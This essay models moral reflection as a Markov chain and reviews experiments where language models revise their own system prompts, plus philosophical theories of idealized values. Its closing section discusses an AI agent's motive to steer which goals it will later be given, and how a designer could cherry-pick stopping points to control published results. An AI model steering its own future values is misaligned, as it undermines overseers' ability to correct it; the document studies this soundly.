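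In this model, reversibility requires every influence to be mutual, so that judgment i affects judgment j as strongly as j affects i. In reflection, influence often seems one-sided. Someone who stops believing in free will may change her view of punishment, but changing her view of punishment may have little effect on her belief in free will. The approximate reversibility that Song and colleagues measured in language-model agents doesn't settle whether this one-sidedness matters for values.

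If a transcript records each reconsideration, we can get around this problem by estimating directly how each judgment responds to the others when the reflector reviews it, then simulating the estimated rule from many starting points. This method doesn't require reversibility or independent samples, but it still requires variation in the data and the right family of models.

Jayakumar and colleagues prove their results for samples from a strongly metastable distribution, but it is still an open question when a run much shorter than the mixing time will produce one. A distribution that barely changes is not necessarily strongly metastable, as in the example of the walker on the circle.

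We can test the prediction of an unvisited system by starting some copies of a simulated deliberator in it. If they stay near the predicted level of agreement, the system is at least metastable for the simulation, and we can count crossings from it too. A person who has only ever held X can read the description of Y and say whether she finds it attractive, but she would be judging it while still holding X.

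## Reading a real case: language models that revise their own instructions

A language model that rewrites its own instructions is a simulated deliberator that anyone can copy, restart and follow step by step. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) ran 54 such deliberations. The study is about self-improvement in AI systems, but 29 of the 54 final sets of instructions were mainly about values or identity. More than half of the runs ended when the model generated a statement that it had converged.

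### How the runs worked

Each run began with an empty *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. The model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and wrote notes on the results. It could then reject the draft, adopt it, or end the run by declaring convergence. If it adopted the draft, it also wrote a handover message for the version of itself that would make the next revision.

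Stroganov gave six models three kinds of task. In freedom mode they had no goal, in happiness mode they had to make themselves happier, and in improvement mode they had to make themselves better, in whatever sense they chose. Each model did three runs in each mode, usually with a limit of 20 revisions.

| Model | Runs that declared convergence | Average revisions per run | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
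| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 4% |

(One GPT-4o run continued to 101 revisions without stopping. The average counts it as 20.)

The model declared convergence in 31 runs: 15 of 18 in freedom mode, nine in happiness mode and seven in improvement mode. GPT-5.1 stopped in all three of its freedom runs and in none of its happiness runs, so whether a run stops can depend on the task as well as the model. These rates are rough because there were so few runs. Stopping in nine out of nine runs is consistent with a true rate as low as 72%, and stopping in three out of three is consistent with a true rate as low as 37%.

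### What a declaration of convergence means

A model declares convergence when it decides to stop, having found no further change worth making by its own tests. Six of the Claude runs stopped after a single revision, which took the prompt from empty to its final form. These runs can't show whether the values in the final prompt would have lasted through further revisions.

The decision also affects which prompts become final. Suppose a model moves freely between two kinds of prompt and would spend half its time with each. The first kind usually passes its tests, so the model stops there with probability 0.3 per revision, compared with 0.03 for the second. About 91% of runs would then end with the first kind, although its probability under π is 50%. To learn about π, an experimenter would have to let the model keep revising after its declaration.

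GPT-4o, by contrast, rarely stopped revising. Excluding the first revision, which every run made, it stopped at one of 235 opportunities, while Claude Opus stopped at nine of 25. Even the run of 101 revisions doesn't show that GPT-4o would have continued forever, since a run that long is compatible with a 3% chance of stopping at each revision.

### Whether the long runs had settled

Whether GPT-4o's long run settled depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the wording, the run never settled, because about 30% of the distinct words in each prompt were new. But many of the changes were cosmetic. At revision 50, for example, the model replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", and kept the same eight sections.

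Stroganov also checked whether the revisions changed the model's answers. For 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, he took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. GPT-4o then chose the better answer twice, once with the answers in each order, without being told which prompt had produced which. Its choice flipped with the order for all 20 pairs, so he counted every pair as indistinguishable.

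This result is slightly weaker than it sounds. A judge guessing at random would pick the same answer in both orders about half the time, so 20 flips in a row mean that GPT-4o was choosing by position. The answers may have differed, but by too little to outweigh that bias. Even so, the obvious reading is that the prompts kept moving among variants that made little difference to the answers, much like the swaps between A1 and A2.

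In the same audit, GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from its older prompt in eight comparisons and the answer from its newer prompt in three. It had no consistent preference in the other seven. The older answers were often shorter and more focused. So a model can keep adopting revisions that make its answers worse by its own judgment. The models wrote 631 notes in improvement mode and never considered in them that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

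Grok-4 shows the opposite problem with comparing wordings. In improvement mode, its consecutive prompts soon became almost identical, but the small changes were mostly additions. One revision added only the words "health literacy" to a list. In one run, such additions lengthened the prompt from 78 words to 212. The similarity between consecutive prompts looks like convergence, but a process that keeps growing has not reached a stationary distribution.

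One of Gemini-3 Pro's happiness runs went through a series of personas, each of which criticized the one before. The Weaver appeared at revisions 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener at revisions 5, 11, 15 and 20. The Gardener always came right after the Weaver, but the Weaver never came right after the Gardener. This suggests a loop that runs mostly in one direction, though three transitions are little evidence. The run's final prompt describes the Gardener only because the limit was 20 revisions, and it would have described the Weaver if the limit had been 19.

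The prompt is also only part of the state, because the next revision depends on the handover message and the revision number as well. The instructions mention the number, and Gemini's personas refer to themselves by it. Because the number only goes up, no complete state can recur, so strictly speaking the chain has no stationary distribution π. We can treat the prompt and message as the state only if the number has little effect on what the model does.

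### Fifty-four runs from one start

All 54 runs began with the same empty prompt, so they cannot show whether the result depends on the start. In the four-position example, if three reflectors start at A1 and take 20 steps each, there is a 94% chance that all three end up putting welfare first. Three independent draws from π would all put welfare first less than 1% of the time. Agreement between short runs from the same start is therefore poor evidence about the long run.

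This affects how to read the main evidence that each model has its own values. Stroganov checked every final prompt for 14 families of value words, such as words for honesty. For each pair of prompts, he divided the number of families they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for two by different models. If every prompt contained eight families, two prompts by the same model would share about six, and two by different models about five. A test that shuffled the model labels showed that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the same difference would appear whether each model had reached its own long-run distribution or every run had stayed close to where it began.

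Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most of each model's runs, as early as the first revision. They probably come from training. When Stroganov asked the models about their values without a system prompt, all five that were still available gave answers closer to their own final prompts than to those of other models. The margins were small, between 0.03 and 0.17 on the same scale. Because the trained model already has strong tendencies, an empty prompt is not a neutral start.

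However, a value's early appearance isn't evidence against convergence. The undecided reflector in an earlier example reached π in one step, and a model strongly disposed toward honesty might return to it from any starting prompt. An experimenter could test this by starting the model with a prompt that puts flattery ahead of truth, but none of the 54 runs started that way.

The runs also measure what models write about their values, which may differ from how they act. Claude Sonnet did not list safety as a value in any of its nine runs, but the Claude models did write it into their prompts as a rule. GPT-4o kept the words for the shared values through 100 revisions that made no detectable difference to its answers. Stroganov did not compare early and late prompts on any outside test of behaviour, and each model judged itself in the audit.

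The study is a single-author preprint, and Claude, one of the six models it compares, helped write it. The developers of all six have since released newer models, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems, but the problems of a shared start and a voluntary stop would arise with any model.

### A curve fitted to ten generations

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a language model on 50,000 passages of text, had it write 50,000 new passages, trained the next model on those, and continued for ten generations. They trained every generation from the same base model, so the text is the state and the transition rule stays fixed. They started some runs from ordinary text and others from artificial text with a perfectly regular grammar, using five random seeds for each condition.

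The study is about language rather than values. One of its measures, which we can call systematicity, is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. The figures for the model LLaMA-2 are:

| Starting text | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Perfectly regular | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Someone who stopped at generation 3 would have concluded that the process makes language more systematic. By generation 10 it had done the reverse.

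The gap between the two starts shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, which works out at a decay rate of about 0.17 per generation. Guo and colleagues estimated the rate differently, from the size of the change between one generation and the next. They fitted the curve

Δ(n) = Δ(0) × e^(−0.18n),

where Δ(n) is the change at generation n. Since e^(−0.18 × 17) is about 0.05, they predicted that the process would be 95% complete by generation 17.

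The two rates agree well, but the fit is doubtful. The paper does not specify which measure was fitted, and elsewhere it estimates 25 to 30 generations for the same setting. If the curve is right, the change per generation over the last three generations should be about three-quarters smaller than the change in the first. The loss of different words in use roughly halves, from about 1,600 in the first generation to about 800 per generation at the end. But the share of English verbs with regular forms rose by 0.02 in the first generation and was still rising by about 0.023 per generation at the end.

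Even a perfect fit to ten generations could not rule out a slower process. Suppose someone follows many reflectors from A1 for ten steps in the four-position example and records the share at A1 after each step. The share falls quickly toward one half, with each step leaving 60% of the remaining gap. A curve fitted to these figures would predict 95% convergence by step 6. But the relaxation time is 800 steps, and the long-run share at A1 is 10%. The slow component changes the share so little in ten steps that the fitted curve levels off near one half.

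Rare jumps are just as easy to miss. Two starting texts, each run with five seeds for ten generations, give 100 generations in all. That is too few to rule out a small chance per generation of jumping to a very different kind of language, just as 100 steps without a jump would be.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the revisions to end up in the same place wherever they start. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners, each learning from the previous one's output, converges to their shared prior (the beliefs they hold before seeing any data). Guo and colleagues apply this result to trained language models only as an analogy.

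The rule for accepting new text also affected the result. In one condition, a larger model scored the passages on tests such as answering questions about them, and only the highest-scoring 70% went on to the next generation. Systematicity at generation 10 was 0.48, compared with 0.33 when a random 70% went on. If value deliberations behave the same way, changing who reviews the drafts could change where the process leads as well as how fast it gets there.

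### Conversations and paraphrases that settle

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model, describes a case where stopping early changes the outcome. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". Almost all the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. By turn 30, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, emoji and nearly empty messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

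When the two copies could end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, and usually reached a natural close before the spiritual material appeared. Those transcripts would seem complete to a reader who had never seen a longer one. The 30-turn transcripts have the same weakness, because they can't show where the conversations would be by turn 300.

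An interviewee in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same course. They began with similar instructions, so this is again agreement among conversations with a shared start. There is a little evidence from conversations that began differently. In tests where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. According to the summary of an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the state also appeared in conversations that began with hostility.

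So the state can attract conversations from quite different starts, but perhaps slowly. If the chance of entering it were constant, 13% in 50 turns would mean an average wait of about 360 turns. (The other speaker in those tests was an auditor with its own aims, so the transition rule was different too.)

Asterisk also describes the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that a slight leaning, such as one toward kindness, grows stronger as each copy responds to the other. If he is right, the end of a long conversation may greatly exaggerate an initially weak preference.

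Repeated paraphrasing produces cycles. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. For paragraphs, versions two rounds apart differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a direct paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched models from round to round.

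Part of the regularity came from the procedure, because the experimenters kept the most probable of ten candidates each time. The cycle weakened when they chose one at random. When they also gave the model the previous version, it went into a cycle of three rounds instead. This memory changed the pattern, and a handover message might do the same.

Anyone looking for convergence should therefore compare versions that are different numbers of revisions apart. Stroganov measures word overlap only between each prompt and the one before it, so a model alternating between two prompts would seem to be changing constantly. Huang and colleagues could see the alternation in their pathology reports because they tracked the entries themselves.

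Wang and colleagues also disturbed the process by editing 5% of the text in each round. Replacing words with synonyms hardly affected the cycle, while swapping words weakened it more. This kind of test can show that a process returns after a small push, but it can't distinguish a metastable state from the long-run result, because a reflector in A would also return to her usual routine.

### An experiment with several starts

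We know of no published experiment that runs moral reflection from several starting points and compares the results. Stroganov's framework could be adapted to run one.

The experimenter would write some starting prompts that put welfare first and others that put liberty first, in several wordings. They could also include some that do neither, such as prompts that favor deference to tradition. Some runs should start from prompts that earlier runs reached on their own, in case the model abandons the written ones too easily.

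The instructions should leave out the revision number, and there should be no handover message, so that the transition rule stays fixed. The model may still declare convergence, but the experimenter only records this and asks for another revision.

Each revised prompt should be labeled by how the model behaves under it. After each revision, a fresh copy of the model with the new prompt answers a fixed set of moral dilemmas several times. A different model, which doesn't know where the run started, then labels the answers "welfare first" or "liberty first". Repeating this for the same prompt gives the error rate, which matters because a wrong label looks like a crossing.

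The main quantity to measure is the gap between the share of copies that put welfare first among those that started there and the same share among those that started with liberty. If revisions followed the transition rule of the four-position example, this gap would be exactly 0.99875^t after t revisions, or about 0.88 after 100. Either group would look settled on its own, but the large gap would show that they have not reached π.

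With 200 copies in each group, the gap at revision 100 would have a typical error of about 0.02, so the estimated relaxation time would usually fall between about 660 and 1,010 revisions if the true value is 800. We should also see about 19 crossings from welfare to liberty and five back. Those crossings would be enough to show that copies move in both directions, but the ratio of the two rates would have a typical error of about 50%. Estimating π well would take several thousand copies, as before.

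The gap and the crossings together allow these readings:

| Gap between the groups | Crossings | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Closes | In both directions | The copies have forgotten these starts, and their shares estimate π for the positions they can reach |
| Stays wide | In both directions | The groups are in different metastable sets, and the crossing rates estimate π |
| Stays wide | In one direction only | One position may be absorbing, or returns from it may be very rare |
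| Stays wide | None | The positions may be permanent or only very durable, and the data give upper limits on the crossing rates |

If the gap repeatedly widens and narrows, the copies may be cycling, and the experimenter should average over whole cycles before using the table.

Longer runs can also test the estimates. At the example's rates, the gap should be about 0.29 after 1,000 revisions. Continuing fifty copies from each group that far would measure the gap to within about 0.09. A much wider gap would suggest that some copies change position less readily than the short runs implied, perhaps because the label "welfare first" covers several positions that differ in how long they last.

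The full experiment, with 400 copies making 100 revisions each, would need more than 200,000 test conversations in addition to the dilemmas. This assumes the same rate as Stroganov's models, which held 3,727 conversations over 690 revisions, or about 5.4 per revision.

A much smaller pilot could check whether the start matters. Running 20 copies from each of two starts, with 20 revisions per copy, would make 800 revisions, only slightly more than in the original study. At the example's rates, 19 or 20 copies in the first group would still put welfare first at the end, and probably none in the second would.

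## Deciding which distribution has a claim to be the idealized values

Even if an experiment like this one gave us every transition probability in the four-position example, we would still have to decide what counts as "the values she would hold after reflection". At least three distributions fit that phrase, and they can favour opposite answers.

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something that we "would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". He then asks, among other things, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. If reflection is random, the definition also needs to specify how long reflection lasts and how likely we must be to value the thing. Neither Lewis nor the other philosophers below had Markov chains in mind, so the applications to transition rules are ours.

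### Three candidates

- The *long-run distribution* is π, which depends only on the transition rule.
- The *horizon distribution* gives the probability of each position when the deliberation stops, given where the reflector started.
- The *settling chances* are the probabilities that she first settles in each metastable set, given where she started.

In the four-position example, we can count a reflector as settled once she has held both positions in a pair without leaving the pair. To cover people with no firm view, we add an "undecided" position. An undecided reflector moves to A or B with equal probability at the first step and never becomes undecided again. The table gives the probability of welfare first.

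| Start | Long run (π) | Horizon of 100 steps | Horizon of 1,000 steps | First settles in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20% | 91% | 43% | 99.5% |
| Undecided | 20% | 47% | 29% | 50% |
| B1 | 20% | 2% | 14% | 0.1% |

For someone who starts at A1, liberty is more probable than welfare under π, but welfare is almost certain under the settling chances. Under the horizon distribution, welfare is more probable at 100 steps and liberty is more probable at 1,000.

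The candidates do agree on some things. If the horizon is long enough for the reflector to settle, each candidate is very nearly a mixture of the same two local equilibria:

w × (local equilibrium of A) + (1 − w) × (local equilibrium of B).

The three candidates differ only in the weight w, which is 0.2, 0.91 or 0.995 for a start at A1 and a horizon of 100 steps. All three split A's probability evenly between A1 and A2. In the model of 50 judgments, they also give the same prediction of how coherent her judgments will become. We need to choose between the candidates only for questions on which the metastable sets differ.

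### The limit view

In 1878 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion that all who investigate are fated to agree on in the end. The limit view applies the same idea to values. On this view, only values that survive unlimited reflection are free of accident, so π is the natural candidate for the idealized values.

In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith explains why accident seems to matter. People love the city they grew up in, and nobody thinks Berliners are mistaken to love Berlin rather than Leningrad. But Smith argues that we would rightly panic if our concern for justice turned out to be like this, because we could no longer think that someone who cares nothing for justice is mistaken.

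In *The Moral Problem*, Smith proposed that something is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would desire it. He required this convergence to exclude merely idiosyncratic desires. Coherence alone seemed too weak a test because, as Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, people can want very different things even when each person's desires are general, unified and coherent.

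This doesn't require everyone to like the same drinks. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) explains Smith's view that a beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to go to the wine bar if he preferred wine. Sobel contrasts tastes with what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Fully rational people would therefore have to agree on which preferences are matters of taste, and on all their ideals. In a Markov model, a beer drinker and a wine drinker who agreed on all this could share a state.

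However, π does not give the agreement that Peirce and Smith were looking for. By the convergence theorem, everyone with the same transition rule ends up with the same *probabilities* of holding each view. If two such people reflect independently for a very long time, both will put welfare first with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both will put liberty first with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They will disagree the remaining 32% of the time, however long they continue.

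No position in the example survives unlimited reflection either, since the reflector eventually leaves each one. Only an absorbing state would survive, and the earlier example of one was a creed that treats doubt as a sin. A follower of Peirce could exclude this creed on the grounds that adopting it ends inquiry without completing it. That seems right, but someone then has to decide which changes of mind count as reflection, and π depends on that decision.

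Sobel also questions why agreement should matter. He could rationally lack his preference for chocolate ice cream, but it still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. He sees nothing incoherent in the idea that all reasons are like this. On Smith's view, someone who deliberated perfectly and then learned that other perfect deliberators wanted different things would have no reason to do anything. Smith now says the answer in *The Moral Problem* was wrong. He still thinks morality is objective, but he looks for its basis in what it is to be an agent.

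Defenders of the limit view have a good answer to the common complaint that nobody could ever reflect for long enough, which is that a definition doesn't have to come with a way of finding what it defines. A coin has a definite chance of landing heads even though nobody can toss it forever, and a hundred tosses are evidence of that chance. The equations that define π refer only to single steps, so π is a fact about how the reflector is disposed to respond at each position she might occupy, and it doesn't require an infinite reflection even in principle. The mixing time affects how much a short run can show about π, but not whether π defines her idealized values.

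But π depends partly on very slight dispositions. Suppose the reflector's probability of crossing from A to B falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 per step. Her chance of staying in A for 100 steps rises from 90% to 99%, and her friends would probably not notice the difference. Yet the long-run share of "welfare first" rises from 20% to 71%. It would be strange if her deepest values depended on whether she would abandon a view once in a thousand steps or once in ten thousand.

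### Opposed values and the same transition rule

Suppose Anna starts at A1, Ben starts at B1, and both follow the transition rule of the four-position example. Their distributions approach the same π, so the limit view gives them the same idealized values. Under π, liberty comes first with probability 0.8. This holds for Anna even if she has spent her life trying to reduce suffering, because the calculation of π doesn't use that fact.

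This is the main objection to the limit view. Loeb (1995) describes two intuitions behind full-information theories, which define a person's good by what she would want if she knew all the facts. The first is that her good must be connected to what moves her. The second is that the motivations she would have with full information are better than her present ones. Anna may feel that π fits the second intuition but not the first.

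A defender can reply that the transition rule is Anna's own. It describes which arguments persuade her, how much inconsistency she tolerates and how easily she changes her mind. These traits may be more central to her character than a view she got from her parents. If she and Ben respond to every argument in the same way, perhaps they differ only because of how they happened to be raised.

The trouble is that a transition rule combines Anna's responses with her surroundings. Suppose that at each step in A she meets a serious challenge to welfare with probability 0.01, and that a challenge persuades her one time in ten. In B she meets a serious challenge to liberty with probability only 0.0025, and again it persuades her one time in ten. These numbers give the crossing probabilities of the example:

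0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and 0.0025 × 0.1 = 0.00025.

Anna is equally likely to give up either view when challenged. Liberty is four times as common as welfare in the long run only because her library contains more attacks on welfare. If she met challenges to both views equally often, π would give each view 50%. Before calling π her idealized values, we would have to specify a fair supply of arguments, which is itself a value judgment.

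The way Anna responds to arguments can also be an accident of her upbringing. If a religious school taught her to distrust clever objections, she may have a different transition rule from Ben, and therefore a different π. Reflecting forever would remove the influence of the views she learned at school but not of the habits. Lillehammer points out that the rational process Smith has in mind is the same for all agents and includes learning all the relevant facts. Under that assumption, a difference in habits cannot make people diverge.

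Finally, people revise their standards of reasoning too. If Anna found that her standards led her to stop caring about suffering, she might decide the standards were at fault. But anything reflection can change belongs in the state, because it affects what she will do next. Her present standards are then part of her starting point, and π doesn't depend on them either, provided the larger process still satisfies the convergence theorem. So the defender can call π hers only because of the part of her reasoning that no reflection would change. That part might be very small, and she might not recognize it as especially her own.

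### Why longer reflection should be better

*Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) raises a difficulty for every theory that defines values by reflection. We have good reason to check that a watch has a fresh battery, because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's responses make things valuable, it is unclear why her responses after reflection should count for more than the ones she has now.

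If values are independent of us, as a room's temperature is independent of the thermometer, then long reflection can help us find them. A thermometer taken from a cold drawer needs a few minutes to reach the temperature of the room, and reflection similarly needs time before its starting point stops mattering. Waiting that long removes one source of error. It doesn't correct a transition rule that steadily favours a false view, just as it doesn't correct a thermometer with a misprinted scale. On this picture, π is at best evidence of the right values and doesn't define them.

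If reflection has nothing independent to track, a defender of the limit view needs another reason to wait for the limit. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later paper answering a reply by Sobel, observes that idealizing theories rarely count all of our actual responses and privilege some instead. One reason to do so is that people want things under descriptions that may be false. Yudkowsky's Fred wants the diamond but asks for the wrong box, so he has good reason to listen to a Fred who knows where the diamond is.

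This is a good reason to correct factual mistakes, but not to reflect for longer than that takes. Once Anna knows everything relevant about the effects of welfare policies and of liberty, she may still move between A and B for thousands of steps as she changes how she weighs them. Fred's case gives her no reason to continue until her starting point no longer matters. So Enoch's challenge is harder to meet for the limit view than for a view that asks for less reflection.

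### The finite view

On the finite view, reflection has authority when the person could recognize it as her own and carry it out. On this view, her idealized values are the horizon distribution from her actual start.

Critics of full-information theories, including Sobel, Connie Rosati and Loeb, provide some support for this. Sobel argued in 1994 that what a way of life is like for someone depends on what she has already experienced. Someone who tried every possible life in turn might react differently depending on the order, so "her fully informed reaction" may not exist. A defender of π could accept this and average over the possible orders. Averaging does less to answer Rosati's 1995 argument that taking in so much information could change a person so deeply that her reactions no longer had authority for the person she had been.

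A short reflection reduces this risk. Making each step acceptable doesn't remove it, because Anna could endorse each of 785 changes as she made it and still end up more likely to put liberty first than welfare first. Someone who wants to recognize the result therefore has to limit the total change as well as the size of each step.

The obvious objection is that the horizon is arbitrary. If Anna's idealized values are the ones that are most probable at the horizon, then welfare ranks first if the horizon is step 784, and liberty ranks first if it is step 785. No fact about Anna makes either horizon the right one, and a theory of her values shouldn't depend on when a grant ends.

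The finite view can avoid much of this problem when the process has widely separated time scales. Between steps 10 and 100, Anna has had time to settle within A but usually not to leave it, and her chance of putting welfare first falls only from 99% to 91%. Any horizon in this range gives about the same result, which is close to her settling chances. Since the settling chances don't require a horizon, someone attracted to the finite view has a good reason to prefer them to the distribution at any particular step. This solution isn't available for a process without separate time scales, such as the random walk around a circle.

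The chance of settling on a particular view still depends on where a person starts. If Anna's parents brought her up to put welfare first and Ben's brought him up to put liberty first, each will almost certainly keep their parents' view. On Smith's 1989 view, this would make their values as arbitrary as love of Leningrad. Sobel would be less troubled, because he finds nothing wrong with commitments that give reasons to one person but not another. Both can accept that reflection should correct Anna's factual mistakes, but they disagree about whether a commitment that survives this correction needs further defence.

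### The plural view

We could also treat each metastable set as an admissible idealization. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. A relativist can deal with differences between people by saying that things are valuable relative to each person. Treating every metastable set as admissible extends this to a single person, who may have several sets of idealized values, none with a better claim than the others.

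Such an answer can still be informative. If everyone in A and everyone in B condemns cruelty, then Anna's idealized values definitely condemn it. Yudkowsky similarly limited his proposal to matters on which extrapolated wishes agree. The plural view can also rule out a compromise. In the model of 50 judgments at coupling 1.5, an even split between systems X and Y is the least stable state and belongs to neither metastable set. On this view, the idealized values of a person torn between X and Y don't lie halfway between them.

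If every metastable set were admissible for everyone, though, Anna and Ben would again get the same answer. We can avoid this by admitting only the sets in which a person has a reasonable chance of first settling. With a cutoff of 5%, Anna's idealized values put welfare first, Ben's put liberty first, and an undecided person has two admissible answers. Any cutoff from 1% to 49% gives the same result here, but the choice would matter more in a landscape with dozens of sets.

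The number of admissible answers also depends on the time scale. Over one or two steps, each of the four positions looks like a separate stopping place. Over 100 steps there are two metastable sets, and over tens of thousands there is only one, with local equilibrium π. At the longest time scale, the plural view becomes the limit view. Someone who accepts two answers for the undecided person has to explain why 100 steps is a better scale than 100,000. One possible reason is that people have to live by their values, and 100 steps may be closer to the length of a life.

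A more serious problem is that a set can be hard to leave for bad reasons. Almost any settled position will look right to someone who has settled in it, so her approval is weak evidence that she got there by good reflection. The exit probability doesn't help either. Compare two communities that people leave with probability 0.0001 per step:

| Community | Chance of meeting a serious objection | Chance that the objection persuades | Exit probability |
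|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Sealed | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

A member of the open community meets about ten serious objections in 1,000 steps and can nearly always answer them. Members of the sealed community would leave at the first serious objection, but only about one in ten hears one in that time. The two communities are equally metastable as Markov chains with the labels "inside" and "outside", but only the open one has a plausible claim to be an idealization.

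This suggests also requiring that people stay in the set while meeting serious objections to it. Even a transcript much too short to estimate π can provide evidence of this, since we can read which objections came up and how the reflector answered them. Deciding what counts as a serious objection takes judgment, but so does specifying the fair supply of arguments that the limit view needs. For someone like Anna, who starts with definite commitments, the settling chances with this added requirement seem to have the best claim of the three to be the idealized values. They stay connected to what she cares about and don't depend on very rare changes of mind. For someone who starts undecided, they correctly give a tie.

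### No fact of the matter

Some people will conclude that "the values she would hold after reflection" does not describe anything definite. Two people could know Anna's whole transition rule and still disagree about whether her idealized values are π or her settling chances. Observing Anna further would not resolve the disagreement, so perhaps they disagree only about how to use the phrase.

On one version of this position, claims about idealized values are false because they assume a single answer that doesn't exist. Smith considers a similar outcome for morality in the 1989 symposium. If no principles of the kind he describes are valid, judgments that an act is right are strictly speaking false. But he adds that we might instead revise our idea of rightness, for example by adopting a relativistic dispositional theory, so the failure of a demanding definition doesn't force us to give up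 the subject.

The claim that idealized values are never definite also seems too strong. Many useful words have unclear boundaries and still apply clearly in some cases. If Anna's probability of returning from B to A were 0.1 per step instead of 0.00025, then π, the horizon distribution at 100 steps and the settling chances would all give welfare first a probability of about 99%. We could then say that her idealized values put welfare first without deciding which candidate defines them. Whether there is a fact of the matter can therefore differ from person to person, and from question to question for the same person.

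On a milder version, all this holds, but Anna has to choose when the candidates disagree. She can treat π and the settling chances as two sources of advice and decide how far to follow each. She doesn't have to accept what she would think after 100,000 steps if she now finds it repellent, although learning why she would come to think it might change her mind.

But her choice won't be neutral. If Anna wants welfare to come first, she will prefer the settling chances, which give it 99.5%, to π, which gives it 20%. Ben will prefer the settling chances too, because they give liberty 99.9% instead of 80%. So people with firm commitments will tend to favour definitions that depend on the starting point, whatever those commitments are. Anna could try to correct for this by asking which definition she would choose after reflection, but she would then have to say how long that reflection should last.

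## Choosing when to stop

For a reflector who starts in A, liberty overtakes welfare at step 785, so whoever sets the horizon can choose which of the two to announce. The winner changes, but the probability of ranking welfare first falls only from 53% at step 700 to 46% at step 900. Publishing this probability instead of the winner removes most of the power to choose the result.

A designer who can watch the run has far more power. She can make every run end with liberty first by stopping when it first crosses into B, which takes 1,000 steps on average, or get welfare first by stopping immediately. Discarding unwelcome runs works almost as well. About 9% of 100-step runs from A end in B, so she would need about 11 attempts on average to get one, and its published transcript would look like any other. Fixing the stopping rule and the number of runs in advance prevents both tricks, but doesn't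 determine which rule to use.

### Criteria that look only at the final state

In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that the results of most methods for extrapolating someone's values depend more on when the process stops than on where it starts. Typically it stops when the person no longer wants to change. Armstrong calls such a criterion local because it ignores the starting values and the route. His "lotus-eaters", who have followed pleasure into a stupor they don't want to leave, meet this criterion, and so do his "mindless outsourcers", simulated people who destroy their own identities under competitive pressure until nobody is left to object.

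Armstrong illustrates the danger with a game. Two players each start with the number 1,000,000 and take turns adjusting their own number for as long as they want. Both receive the lower of the two numbers in euros, and a player whose number is strictly lower gets two euros extra. (Armstrong doesn't say clearly what the player with the higher number receives, but under this rule the game runs as he describes.) The first player cuts her number to 999,999 and so receives 1,000,001 euros instead of 1,000,000. That leaves the second player with 999,999 euros, which he raises to 1,000,000 by cutting his number to 999,998. From then on, each cut gains one euro for the player who makes it and costs the other player three. After a million cuts the numbers are 1 and 0, the players receive 0 and 2 euros, and neither wants to move.

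They would have lost more with a higher starting number. Armstrong concludes that a local criterion likewise puts no limit on how far someone's values can drift or how bad the result can be.

Unlike the game, though, reflection may not have a steady push in one direction. In the four-position example, a reflector who stops when nothing has changed for 100 steps usually ends in the pair where they began. So a local criterion permits unlimited drift, but the transition rule determines whether drift happens.

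### Armstrong's three remedies

His first remedy is to penalize the process for moving too far from its start. Suppose the penalty makes moves out of the starting pair one-tenth as likely. In the long run, Anna, who starts in A, would put welfare first 71% of the time, and Ben, who starts in B, would do so 2% of the time. Without the penalty, the figure is 20% for both. A penalty like this gives each starting point its own long-run distribution, and whoever sets the penalty's size decides how far apart those distributions are.

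When the process includes an agent that could steer it, such as an AI that asks the questions, another remedy is to remove the agent's motive to steer. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) traces this motive to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. An agent that cares about its current goals has a reason to influence which goals it will be given later. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. Without steering, a targeted process becomes a random walk, which he considers only a partial solution. Like the earlier walker on the circle, it still drifts, but far more slowly than a process pushed steadily in one direction.

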